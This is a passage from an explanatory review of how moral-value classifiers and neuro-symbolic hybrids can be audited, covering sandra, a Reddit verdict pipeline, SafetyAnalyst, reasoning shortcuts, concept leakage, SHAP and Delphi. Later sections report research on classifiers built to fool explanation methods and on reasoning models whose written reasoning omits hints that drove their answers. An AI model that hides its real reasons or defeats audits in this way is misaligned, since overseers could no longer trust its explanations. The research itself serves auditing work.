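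The table sorts the errors by the least evidence that would normally reveal them. "One trace" includes the text that the trace describes.

| Error | Evidence needed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word sense, such as "course" | One trace | Whether the recorded sense fits the sentence |
| Lost polarity, such as loyalty from "dishonest" | One trace | The word as well as its frame |
| Ignored negation or modality | One trace | FRED's marks on the event |
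| Wrong role, such as dishonesty as the thief | One trace | Who or what fills each role |
| Irony or neutral use of a moral word | One trace, if the text makes it clear | The tone and purpose of the whole text |
| Trigger that is too broad, such as "national" | Many cases | Texts in which it is the only trigger for a value |
| Missing word, frame or link to a value | Many cases | A random sample of "non-moral" texts |
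| Trigger lost to FRED's salience rules | Many cases | Words without a node, grouped by their place in the sentence |
| Failed parse | Many cases | How many texts have no graph, and what they have in common |
| Unstated intention, consent or context | Outside evidence | The surrounding conversation and facts about the people involved |
| Doubtful link to a value, such as candour to loyalty | Outside evidence | Judgments and reasons from people who did not build the list |
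| Value missing from the theory | Outside evidence | Moral content that annotators cannot fit to any label |

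## Do hybrids of language models and symbolic rules keep the benefits of both?

In a hybrid pipeline, a neural model extracts roles or facts from a text, and a symbolic component uses them to make a decision. The usual reason for this division, given in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), is that neural methods can handle the variety of ordinary language, while symbolic methods supply reasoning that a person can verify and trace. In value detection, a hybrid could also avoid many of FrameNet's coverage gaps, because a language model can assign a role to a phrase that no database lists.

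The published hybrids keep part of each benefit. A reviewer can check the deciding step exactly, and one system is about as accurate as a strong language model of its time. But the reviewer has to trust the extracted facts, which people often disagree with.

### Values as sets of roles

Some of the people who worked on the frame-based detector later built a reasoner called sandra. *Sandra* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of descriptions and situations. A description is a set of roles, and a situation is a set of things that could fill them. A situation satisfies a description if it contains something to fill each role.

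In an example used to explain sandra, a situation contains Bob, a company called ENCOM and a laptop. The situation fits the descriptions of both a purchase and winning a contest, which have the same three roles of consumer, business and item. A standard logic program that treated the two as incompatible would report a contradiction, but sandra returns both as possible readings.

A situation can also satisfy a description partly. The score is then the share of roles that it fills:

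score = roles of the description that the situation fills / all roles of the description

Suppose harm had four roles (Agent, Victim, Instrument and Injury) and care had three (Agent, Beneficiary and Need). These lists are invented and much shorter than the real ones. In "The guard hit the prisoner with a baton", the guard is the Agent, the prisoner the Victim and the baton the Instrument. The sentence scores 3/4 = 0.75 for harm and 1/3 ≈ 0.33 for care, which scores above zero only because the guard fills its Agent role. Each score is a count of the roles filled, divided by the number of roles, though Lazzari and colleagues call it a probability.

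The score depends on which roles are filled, not on who fills them. "The prisoner hit the guard with a baton" therefore gets the same score, so sandra, like the older detector, cannot distinguish the two sentences.

Lazzari and colleagues prove that sandra's conclusions follow from its definitions. The proof covers the step from roles to scores, but not the step in which another program decides that the guard is the Agent.

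### A test on generated sentences

Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Moral Values*, applied sandra to ValueNet's moral foundations. They needed sentences with labelled roles, so they had Mistral-7B, a small open language model, write them. Each prompt gave three example sentences that expressed the same value, with their roles marked, and asked for a new sentence using 2 to 15 randomly chosen roles. The prompts never mentioned values. They requested 1,000 sentences for each of ten values and violations, leaving out liberty and betrayal because no existing frame evokes them.

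Mistral made up roles in 1,166 of the 10,000 sentences. The researchers discarded these sentences and any that their program could not read properly, which left 6,844.

The label on each sentence is the value whose examples were in the prompt, and nobody checked whether the sentence expressed that value. Lazzari and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the sentences and found it more positive for values such as loyalty than for violations such as cheating. This is some reassurance, but a sentence with the right tone can still express a different value from the one on its label.

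When the researchers ran sandra on the sentences, only 30% scored highest on their labelled value, compared with about 10% expected from guessing among ten values. The labels could be wrong, or the descriptions could be too similar to separate the values. Lazzari and colleagues favour the second explanation because the descriptions share many general roles, such as Agent and Time. Without human labels, it is hard to know how much each problem contributes.

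The length of the descriptions probably makes this worse. They average 51 roles, so if each phrase filled one role, a sentence with 15 roles would fill less than a third of a typical description. The ranking of two values may then depend on one or two phrases.

Picking the highest score worked poorly, so the researchers instead gave all ten scores to standard classifiers and trained these on two-thirds of the sentences. They did the same with word counts, weighted to favour distinctive words, and then with the scores and the counts together. These are the accuracies on the remaining third for four of the eight classifiers:

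| Classifier | sandra's scores | Word counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Single decision tree | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| LightGBM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The best accuracy among the eight classifiers was 0.50 with sandra's scores alone, 0.49 with word counts alone and 0.62 with both. The roles therefore add information about which prompt produced a sentence. It is less clear that they add as much information about values, because Mistral marked the roles in each test sentence using a prompt that contained examples of one value. It may have copied some of the roles that were common in those examples. A detector for real text would need a separate program to label the roles. Lazzari and colleagues built one for their demonstration website but did not report its accuracy on human-labelled texts.

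LightGBM, the most accurate classifier, scored 0.62 using explainable features, but it is also one of the hardest classifiers to interpret. It combines many decision trees, usually tens of thousands, and Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can follow its decisions directly. A person could follow a single decision tree, but that scored 0.42.

The design also cannot return "non-moral". Almost any sentence has an Agent or a Time, which is enough to partly satisfy several values, so a sentence with no moral content would usually still be assigned some degree of harm or loyalty.

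### What the weights revealed

Logistic regression is easier to inspect because it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lazzari and colleagues listed the ten features with the largest weights for each value. The word "john" was on the lists for authority, cheating and degradation, and it ranked first for degradation. Other lists included "emma", "samantha" and "eldoria", which looks like the name of an invented place.

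Mistral had evidently reused stock names, and some of them happened to be more common in the sentences for certain values, so the classifier learned to associate those names with those values. Reading the weights exposed this fault. The accuracy score could not have revealed it, because the test sentences came from the same prompts and contained the same names. The fault also means that an unknown part of the accuracy has nothing to do with values.

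Lazzari and colleagues suggest removing names and keeping only verbs and concepts. That would be sensible, but they do not report the accuracy after this change. A filter for names would also leave in "bustling", "dimly" and "lit", which were among the strongest signs of loyalty but look like words that Mistral tends to use in stories.

The symbolic features had problems too. Authority was the only value with its own description among its top ten features. The strongest feature for subversion was the score for care, with a weight of 6.34, compared with 3.70 for the next strongest. An auditor could read that a text was labeled subversion because it satisfied care. That explanation would be faithful, but the auditor would have no good reason to accept it. Lazzari and colleagues think that people may express some violations as a lack of care, or that ValueNet's definitions are too coarse.

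### Weighing the arguments in a dispute

Other hybrids judge conduct instead of detecting values. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) built one for a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The forum takes its official verdict from the most upvoted comment, but Munir and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on the quality of the arguments.

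Their pipeline has GPT-5.1 answer four yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether, according to the comment, the person who posted the story caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. The model also scores the comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias. Two formulas turn these scores into weights:

Weight for harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

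Weight for empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

The next step is weighted MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability. Each answer becomes a constraint, and its weight is the penalty for violating it. A program called Z3 then finds the set of four answers with the lowest total penalty. Fixed rules turn those answers into one of the forum's verdicts. The poster is "not the asshole" if there was no harm, and "the asshole" if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, the verdict is "no assholes here" when the poster showed empathy or apologised, and "everyone sucks here" otherwise.

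In an invented case with four comments, one comment is careful and scores 5 for justification, deliberation and freedom from bias, and 4 for ethical principle and fairness. Its weights are (5 + 5) × 5 = 50 and (4 + 4) × 5 = 40. The other three are hasty, and each scores 3 for freedom from bias and 2 for everything else, so both of its weights are (2 + 2) × 3 = 12.

| Question | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Cheapest answer |
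|---|---|---|---|
| Was there harm? | 50 (careful comment) | 36 (three hasty comments) | Yes |
| Was it intended? | 0 | 86 (all four) | No |
| Did the poster show empathy? | 36 (three hasty comments) | 40 (careful comment) | No |
| Did the poster apologise? | 0 | 76 (all four) | No |

The verdict is "everyone sucks here", although three of the four commenters saw no harm. A reviewer can see that one comment outweighed the rest, and how easily the verdict could change. If GPT-5.1 had given the careful comment 4 for freedom from bias, that comment's weights would have been 40 and 32, and the verdict would have been "no assholes here". With a score of 3, the verdict would have been "not the asshole".

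Munir and colleagues say that the solver enforces logical coherence, but according to their appendix, they gave Z3 no fixed rules linking the four questions. Each question is therefore a separate weighted vote, and adding up the weights by hand gives the same answer. This step allows the program to conclude both that the poster caused no harm and that the harm was intentional. The simplicity makes the decision easy to audit, but most of the judgment happens when GPT-5.1 assigns the scores.

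Another problem is that the yes-or-no format has no option for a comment that never mentions an apology. The natural choice is to code it as a no. If GPT-5.1 does this, many comments that don't mention an apology could outvote the few that report one.

The researchers ran the pipeline on 600 posts, and it changed the forum's verdict in 372 (62%), most often from "not the asshole" to the opposite. They had selected these posts because commenters disagreed about them, so the rate for ordinary posts would probably be lower. The forum's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, not a majority verdict as the researchers call it. The 62% measures how often two methods disagree on hard cases. This disagreement could mean that the forum is often wrong, that the pipeline is, or that the cases have no clear answer.

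Human reviewers agreed with the pipeline on 86% of 50 contested posts, which is better evidence that its verdicts are reasonable. If the pipeline also overturned 62% of the forum's verdicts on these posts, the reviewers could have agreed with the forum on at most 52% of them. But with only 50 posts, sampling error alone would put the true rate of agreement with the pipeline anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The reviewers did not know the forum's verdict or the pipeline's answers to the four questions. Munir and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers had seen the pipeline's final verdict, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. The researchers treat the result as a consistency check, not as proof that the verdicts are right.

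They also had people check GPT-5.1's output for 400 comments, and 81% matched the human reading. In 7% of cases, the model misread what the comment attributed to the poster. Z3 cannot correct these errors because it has no access to the text.

### Trees of harms and benefits

Munir and colleagues fixed their weights in advance, but engineers can also fit weights to examples. In *HarmAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues do this for content moderation, which here means deciding whether a language model could safely answer a user's request. A language model draws up a "harm-benefit tree" that lists the people and groups an answer might affect, the actions that might help or harm them, and the effects of each action, with their likelihood, severity and immediacy. A formula then combines the effects into one score. In a preliminary test, the system gave a harmful request a higher score than a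 harmless one at least 88% of the time.

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, describe a successor that uses two small language models, one for harms and one for benefits. They trained these on trees that larger models had written. The formula has 28 weights and adds up a value for every effect:

value of an effect = action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × immediacy weight

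Benefits count as negative, and the system classes a request as unsafe if the total is above zero. For "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" the total was −0.05, so the system correctly but narrowly judged the request safe. The largest harm, at 0.21, was social damage to people whom scammers might target. Loss of money, the obvious danger of phishing, counted for only 0.07. The tree shows that this is because the model rated the social damage as highly likely and the financial loss as only moderately likely, so a reviewer who found the difference odd would know which rating to question.

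On six public sets of requests, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 with only a prompt and 0.72 for the best specialised classifier. A website for children could raise SafetyAnalyst's weight for sexual content without retraining either of its models, which is a much easier fix than an end-to-end classifier allows. However, SafetyAnalyst was slower, taking 6.1 seconds per request against 0.2 seconds for the specialised classifier.

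The trees are less convincing than the labels. When Li and colleagues asked people to rate individual items, they rated harmful effects as plausible only 54% of the time, compared with 56% for beneficial effects and 77% for the people and groups affected. The labels can still be accurate because each tree is so large that many individual mistakes could cancel out. For harmful requests, the average numbers of people, actions and effects imply about 200 harmful effects per tree and about as many benefits. An auditor who checked a single effect would have little better than even odds of finding one that people considered plausible, and few auditors would read all 400.

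Much of the tree also has little effect on the result. When the researchers scrambled the weights for benefits, F1 on one set of requests fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, while scrambling the weights for harms reduced it to 0.79. With the fitted weights, a benefit counts for less than a tenth as much as a harm, but a reader could easily assume from the long list of benefits that the system had balanced them against the harms.

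### Proofs of wrongdoing

A logic program can also check whether an explanation supports its conclusion. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, using short descriptions of wrongdoing such as "I crushed the frog". Their system, Logic-Explainer, prompts GPT-3.5 for the moral foundation the act violates and the facts that support this answer. GPT-3.5 then translates the facts into formal rules, and a solver tries to build a proof from them.

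If the proof reaches the violation GPT-3.5 named, the system accepts the explanation as valid. Otherwise, it drops the facts the proof did not use, has GPT-3.5 supply missing facts and reconsider its answer, and tries the proof again.

For the frog, the system starts with a rule that physically harming an animal violates care. GPT-3.5 adds that a frog is an animal, that crushing is a kind of compression and that compression involves a pushing force. None of these facts mentions physical harm, so the solver links them to the rule by comparing word meanings numerically. It gives "pushing force" and "physical harm" a similarity of 0.82, which is enough for the proof. The conclusion is right, but the same step would help prove that someone harmed a cat by gently pushing it off a keyboard, because words often occur in similar contexts without one implying the other.

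The researchers tested 166 easier statements and 145 harder ones. These are the results before and after three rounds of correction:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, easier statements | 40% | 65% |
| Valid explanations, harder statements | 32% | 55% |
| F1 for naming the violation, easier statements | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| F1 for naming the violation, harder statements | 0.58 | 0.59 |

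Human annotators had an F1 of about 0.84. GPT-3.5 is old and a current model would probably do better, but the pattern is still informative. On the harder statements, the share of valid explanations rose by 23.5 percentage points while F1 barely changed. An explanation counted as valid if the solver and GPT-3.5 reached the same conclusion, even if that conclusion was wrong.

The corrections did make the explanations more concise, which would save a reviewer time. At first, 87% of the valid explanations for the easier statements contained facts the proof did not need, but after three rounds only 5% did.

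The repairs can also add assumptions. For "I left from the prison without checking out", the solver first found no proof, so GPT-3.5 added that leaving a prison without permission is disobedience towards those who run it. The solver then found a proof. But nothing in the statement shows that the speaker was a prisoner, and the same proof would apply to a visitor who forgot to sign out. The added premise is at least written down, so a reviewer can object to it.

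### Right label, wrong concepts

GPT-3.5 had already learned something about the meaning of words such as "harm" before Quan and colleagues used it. Engineers can instead train the network that extracts the concepts from scratch, using only the final labels. They fix the rule in advance and reward the network when the rule gives the right answer. They hope the network learns the intended concepts, but it may learn different ones. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gets its labels right but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

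The main example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, so its accuracy is perfect. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road because it mistakes them for red lights.

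A text classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose a website removes comments containing a threat or a slur, and trains a network only on which comments its moderators removed. The network could learn to report slurs as threats and threats as slurs. It would then make the right decision about every comment but explain it wrongly. If the site later decided to remove only threats, the network would remove the slurs and leave the threats.

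More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the wrong concepts fit all of it. For example, a network learning to read handwritten digits might be trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on products as well, which rules out this misreading because 3 × 6 is not 20. But a network that swapped 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 would still get both sums and both products right, a shortcut they overlook when they say that only the correct reading remains.

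*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. If the rule is that every threat must have a target, the network can satisfy it by never detecting a threat.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, but this is expensive. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that very few labels can bring a large improvement if the network compares each new input with typical examples of each concept. Engineers can also check for shortcuts in advance. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines how to determine whether a set of rules allows shortcuts, and how much computing this takes.

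The network's confidence is a poor guide for an auditor. Marconato and colleagues report that these networks tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. A better method is to train five to ten networks in a way that encourages them to learn different concepts. If the networks all label accurately but disagree about a concept, the labels alone did not determine its meaning.

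Prompting a general-purpose language model avoids the main cause of these shortcuts, because the rule plays no part in the model's training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training that uses the rule. Of the five tasks tested, training was more accurate on three and prompting on two. The researchers then looked at the questions that only the trained system answered correctly. On the three tasks where they could check the extracted facts, the trained system's facts were right in only 0%, 14% and 16% of these cases. In one case, it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led to the right answer about a family relationship. The prompted system had extracted the true facts, but the rules were too limited to derive an answer from them.

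The moderation and Reddit systems are less exposed to this fault because neither was trained to produce the right final label. Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate trees, and Munir and colleagues did no training. The facts these systems extract can still be wrong, as the human checks found, but training did not reward those errors for producing the right label.

When engineers also train the step that makes the decision, that step can misuse concepts the system extracted correctly. Lazzari and colleagues' classifier did something like this when it treated care as the best sign of subversion.

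### Information hidden in the scores

A concept can also have roughly the right meaning but carry extra information. Researchers study this mainly in concept bottleneck models, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines as two functions in sequence. The first turns the input into a score for each named concept, and the second predicts the label from those scores alone. An auditor who sees the scores should therefore see everything the decision depends on.

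In practice, a score can contain more than its name suggests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in pictures as male or female. It hides the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps to predict the label. This is concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition, in which C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the label and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

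I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The score contains more information about the label than the concept does. Suppose a model gives harmful tweets about a protest a harm score of 0.91 and harmful tweets about a hurricane a score of 0.97. The second function could use a cut-off of 0.94 to label the protest tweets as subversion. The trace would show harm as the reason for the label, when the actual reason was the topic.

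Leakage also makes human corrections unreliable. A reviewer who corrected the protest tweets' score from 0.91 to 1 would be right about the harm but would delete the signal that the label depended on. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can lower a leaking model's accuracy for this reason.

How much a model leaks depends on its design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers, including a test with shuffled concepts. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, shuffling them should reduce its accuracy to chance. One existing type of model leaked strongly because it used information about the label contained in the exact values of its scores. The study's proposed new type showed no sign of leakage.

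However, a low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the label directly from the image. Its leakage is low because the decision doesn't depend on the concepts, which also means the concepts can't explain the decision.

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second function uses it, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but it also removes real differences in the model's confidence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting a model to its listed concepts can make it substantially less accurate. That could easily happen with moral foundations, since annotators find that some texts have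 moral content that fits none of the foundations.

No one seems to have measured leakage in the hybrids for moral text. SafetyAnalyst uses coarse categories such as "high likelihood", so each rating can hide little information. But it adds up all the effects, so the size of the tree also affects the total. Its models list an average of 15 affected people or groups for harmful requests and 10 for harmless ones. Harmful requests may affect more people, or the models may write longer trees for requests they have already classified as harmful. In the second case, the tree is partly a result of the verdict it is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues could test this by limiting every tree to the same number of people or groups and measuring how far F1 falls.

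The Reddit pipeline has a similar weak point in its quality scores. GPT-5.1 processes the post and its comments together, so it could give higher scores to comments that match the verdict it would reach itself. The weighted vote would then mostly reproduce GPT-5.1's verdict. The researchers could check this by rewriting comments to argue equally well for the opposite verdict and seeing whether the scores change.

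## How far can an end-to-end classifier be audited?

An end-to-end classifier does not record the steps behind its labels, but an auditor can still learn a lot about it through four main methods: scoring each word's effect on a label, changing one detail of a text and comparing the outputs, reading the explanations that a language model generates, and inspecting the network's internal activity. These methods can show that a classifier depends on something it should ignore, but none yet fully explains how the classifier reached a particular label.

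### Word attributions

The closest substitute for a list of triggers is a score for each word. SHAP, a common method, divides the classifier's score for a value such as harm among the words according to what each contributed. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Take the phrase "Don't hurt him" and an invented classifier. It scores an empty text at 0.10 for harm, and gives the same score to any fragment without "hurt". It gives "hurt" 0.70, "hurt him" 0.80, "don't hurt" 0.40 and the whole phrase 0.50. To find each word's contribution, SHAP adds the words in every possible order, notes how much the score changes as each one arrives, and takes the average:

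| Order of arrival | "don't" | "hurt" | "him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't, hurt, him | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| don't, him, hurt | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| hurt, don't, him | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| hurt, him, don't | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| him, don't, hurt | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| him, hurt, don't | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Average | −0.15 | +0.50 | +0.05 |

The averages add up to 0.40, the difference between the scores of the whole phrase and an empty text. But a word's average is easy to mistake for the effect of deleting it. Deleting "don't" would raise the score by 0.30, twice the size of its average, because the average includes orders where "don't" is added before "hurt" and has no effect. Three words make eight fragments, but a tweet of 20 words makes more than a million, so in practice programs estimate the averages from a sample.

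In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) used SHAP to compare what classifiers had learned about the seven topics in the Twitter corpus. They trained a BERT model for each topic, starting with tweets from the other six. Their method, Tomea, scores every word in every tweet, merges forms of the same word and adds up the scores to produce a ranked word list for each value and topic. The numbers below are in standard deviations from the average word on each list.

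| Word | Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "equality" | Fairness | 21.9 | 27.7 |
| "fraudulent" | Cheating | 22.6 | 16.0 |
| "treason" | Betrayal | 2.6 | 24.6 |
| "brotherhood" | Purity | 26.9 | 8.3 |

Some of the differences make sense. The strong signs of subversion included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, but "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the first group condemning subversion and the second encouraging it. A fixed trigger list would use the same words for both sets of tweets.

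Other differences may have more mundane causes. Because Tomea adds up a word's scores across all tweets, a common word can outrank a rarer one that has more effect each time it appears. Only 40 of the All Lives Matter tweets were labeled betrayal, compared with 169 of the others, so the model may have seen too few examples to learn much about "treason".

The score for "brotherhood" is the kind of result an auditor wants, since most people would expect the word to signal loyalty. But the classifier, unlike a frame-based pipeline, has no link to delete, so the engineer would have to retrain it to change the score.

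Tomea compares two topics by measuring how far apart the scores of their shared words are. To check these distances, Liscio and colleagues showed 159 people the ten strongest words for one value in three topics and asked which two lists were more alike. Their answers correlated with Tomea's distances at 0.4 on average, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. Liscio and colleagues also tested each model on the other topics. Models did worse on topics that were more distant by Tomea's measure, with a correlation of −0.79. The relationship was reversed for the Baltimore protests and for hate speech, the two topics with the fewest moral labels.

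The second result suggests that the word lists reflect something real about the models, but neither check tests whether the word scores for a particular tweet are faithful. A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring words and see whether the model's score falls further than when random words are removed. But a tweet with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score could fall for that reason.

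A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that explanation methods generate. The explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination. The experiments used tables of personal data rather than text, but SHAP also uses artificial inputs to explain text classifiers.

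### Minimal pairs

An auditor can also test the classifier's behaviour without examining its internals. One way is to use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one detail. If a classifier labels "My Muslim neighbour lent me a ladder" as purity but not "My Danish neighbour lent me a ladder", the auditor has found a fault without needing an explanation. Faithfulness isn't an issue, because the auditor observes the classifier's outputs directly. However, it is hard to know how well results from a few hundred pairs generalise to untested texts.

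Delphi, the Allen Institute's model for judging acts, illustrates both how an end-to-end classifier works and why it is difficult to audit. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. Crowd workers had judged everyday situations, many from Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. On examples held back from training, Delphi predicted the right judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

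Many of the published examples are minimal pairs. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. The training data may explain some of this sensitivity to context. Using a smaller model, Jiang and colleagues compared a training set of only plain situations, such as "ignoring", with a much smaller set that also included situations with added context, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours". The model trained on the smaller, more varied set did better.

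The public soon found worse examples. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million, and wasteful only at $15 billion. The order of these answers is sensible, but the threshold is absurd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reported that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Users also easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Jiang and colleagues, quoted in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, acknowledged that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because of being in a hurry, which they thought it should never accept.

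These failures are compatible with an accuracy of 92.8%. The public demonstration received more than four million queries, so a 7.2% error rate would have produced nearly 290,000 wrong answers. Users were also looking for failures rather than choosing queries at random. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds no fault, the failure rate for similar pairs could still be about 1%, and it could be far higher for texts designed to cause a failure.

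A more basic objection is that testing a classifier requires right answers to compare its outputs with. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that Delphi has no proper source for them. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight, but averaging moral opinions only reproduces the majority view, including its prejudices. The paper's example is hostility to Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. The paper also reports judgments in the data that were not moral. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

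Talat and colleagues' other main complaint is about accountability. Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives a verdict on any act is telling people what they ought to do. Someone who disagrees with the verdict cannot argue with Delphi, and none of the crowd workers is responsible for it.

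In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that their aim is only descriptive. They compare their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments and look for shared patterns. They argue that programming in a set of principles instead would force scientists to impose their own values. They also accept that crowd judgments contain shared prejudices and think that general principles of justice should correct those prejudices, a position Rawls also reached later.

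This reply is convincing if readers treat the output as a prediction of what a group of crowd workers would say. It is less convincing for a website that answered "it's wrong" to anyone who typed in a question, even with a disclaimer. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task more narrowly, as predicting US participants' judgments. It also reports experiments with adding general principles to the model.

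The dispute matters less for some minimal pairs than for others. People have to agree on when killing a bear is wrong to test the bear examples, but to test the two neighbours they only have to agree that a neighbour's religion should make no difference to the label. Auditors could write many more tests of the second kind. But Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, concluded that evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios.

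### Written reasoning

General-purpose language models can explain a label in words. These explanations are easier to read than a table of word scores, and they can mention irony or an unstated intention, which neither word scores nor the triggers in a frame-based trace can express. Writing the reasons before the label can also improve the label, as it did for the models that Becker and colleagues tested on moralizing speech. But this improvement is not evidence that the written reasons determined the label.

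To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions, using hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. A reader who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed the cause of the answer.

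Those models are now old, but newer ones may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that readers are less able to catch problems from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings compare models and do not measure how often stated reasons match the real ones.

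No one seems to have published such a rate for moral labels, but the same design would work, for example with a note beneath each tweet giving the label most annotators chose. The results could well be poor, because labelling a tweet is a short task that a capable model can do without writing anything, so its reasons can be wrong without affecting the label. In a long calculation, a model may need to write down its steps because it can't do them all internally, and an error in the text will then tend to show up in the answer.

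### Internal activity

If the text a model writes is unreliable, an auditor can look at the network itself. A neural network processes text by passing numbers through many small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and which of them affect the output.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined a small open model as it responded to 54 moral prompts, including classic dilemmas, policy questions and 31 versions of the trolley problem, where saving five people means letting one die. The "frame" in the title is the prompt's surface vocabulary, such as levers and rails, and is unrelated to FrameNet.

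Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce, a platform that lists the neurons that respond unusually strongly and gives each a short description written by a language model. After filtering, typically between 21,000 and 50,000 neurons remained per prompt. To find those related to ethics, they searched the descriptions for words such as "moral", "duty" and "harm", then corrected for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in another sense.

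In every group of prompts, about 5% of the neurons counted as ethical. These neurons made up about 20% of the ten most active neurons in the trolley problems, compared with 10% in the other prompts. Other highly ranked neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley. One possible explanation is that a prompt's vocabulary influences the verdict, which would be a serious fault. Another is that some neurons respond to words about levers but have no effect on the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues present the first explanation as a hypothesis and say that their study cannot test it.

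The keyword search makes the 5% hard to interpret. The published list has no entry for killing, death, loyalty, betrayal or purity, so a neuron described as responding to betrayal would not count unless its description also contained a listed word. Trigger lists have the same kind of coverage gap. The descriptions are also a source of error, because Dasdan and colleagues did not check them against these prompts and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

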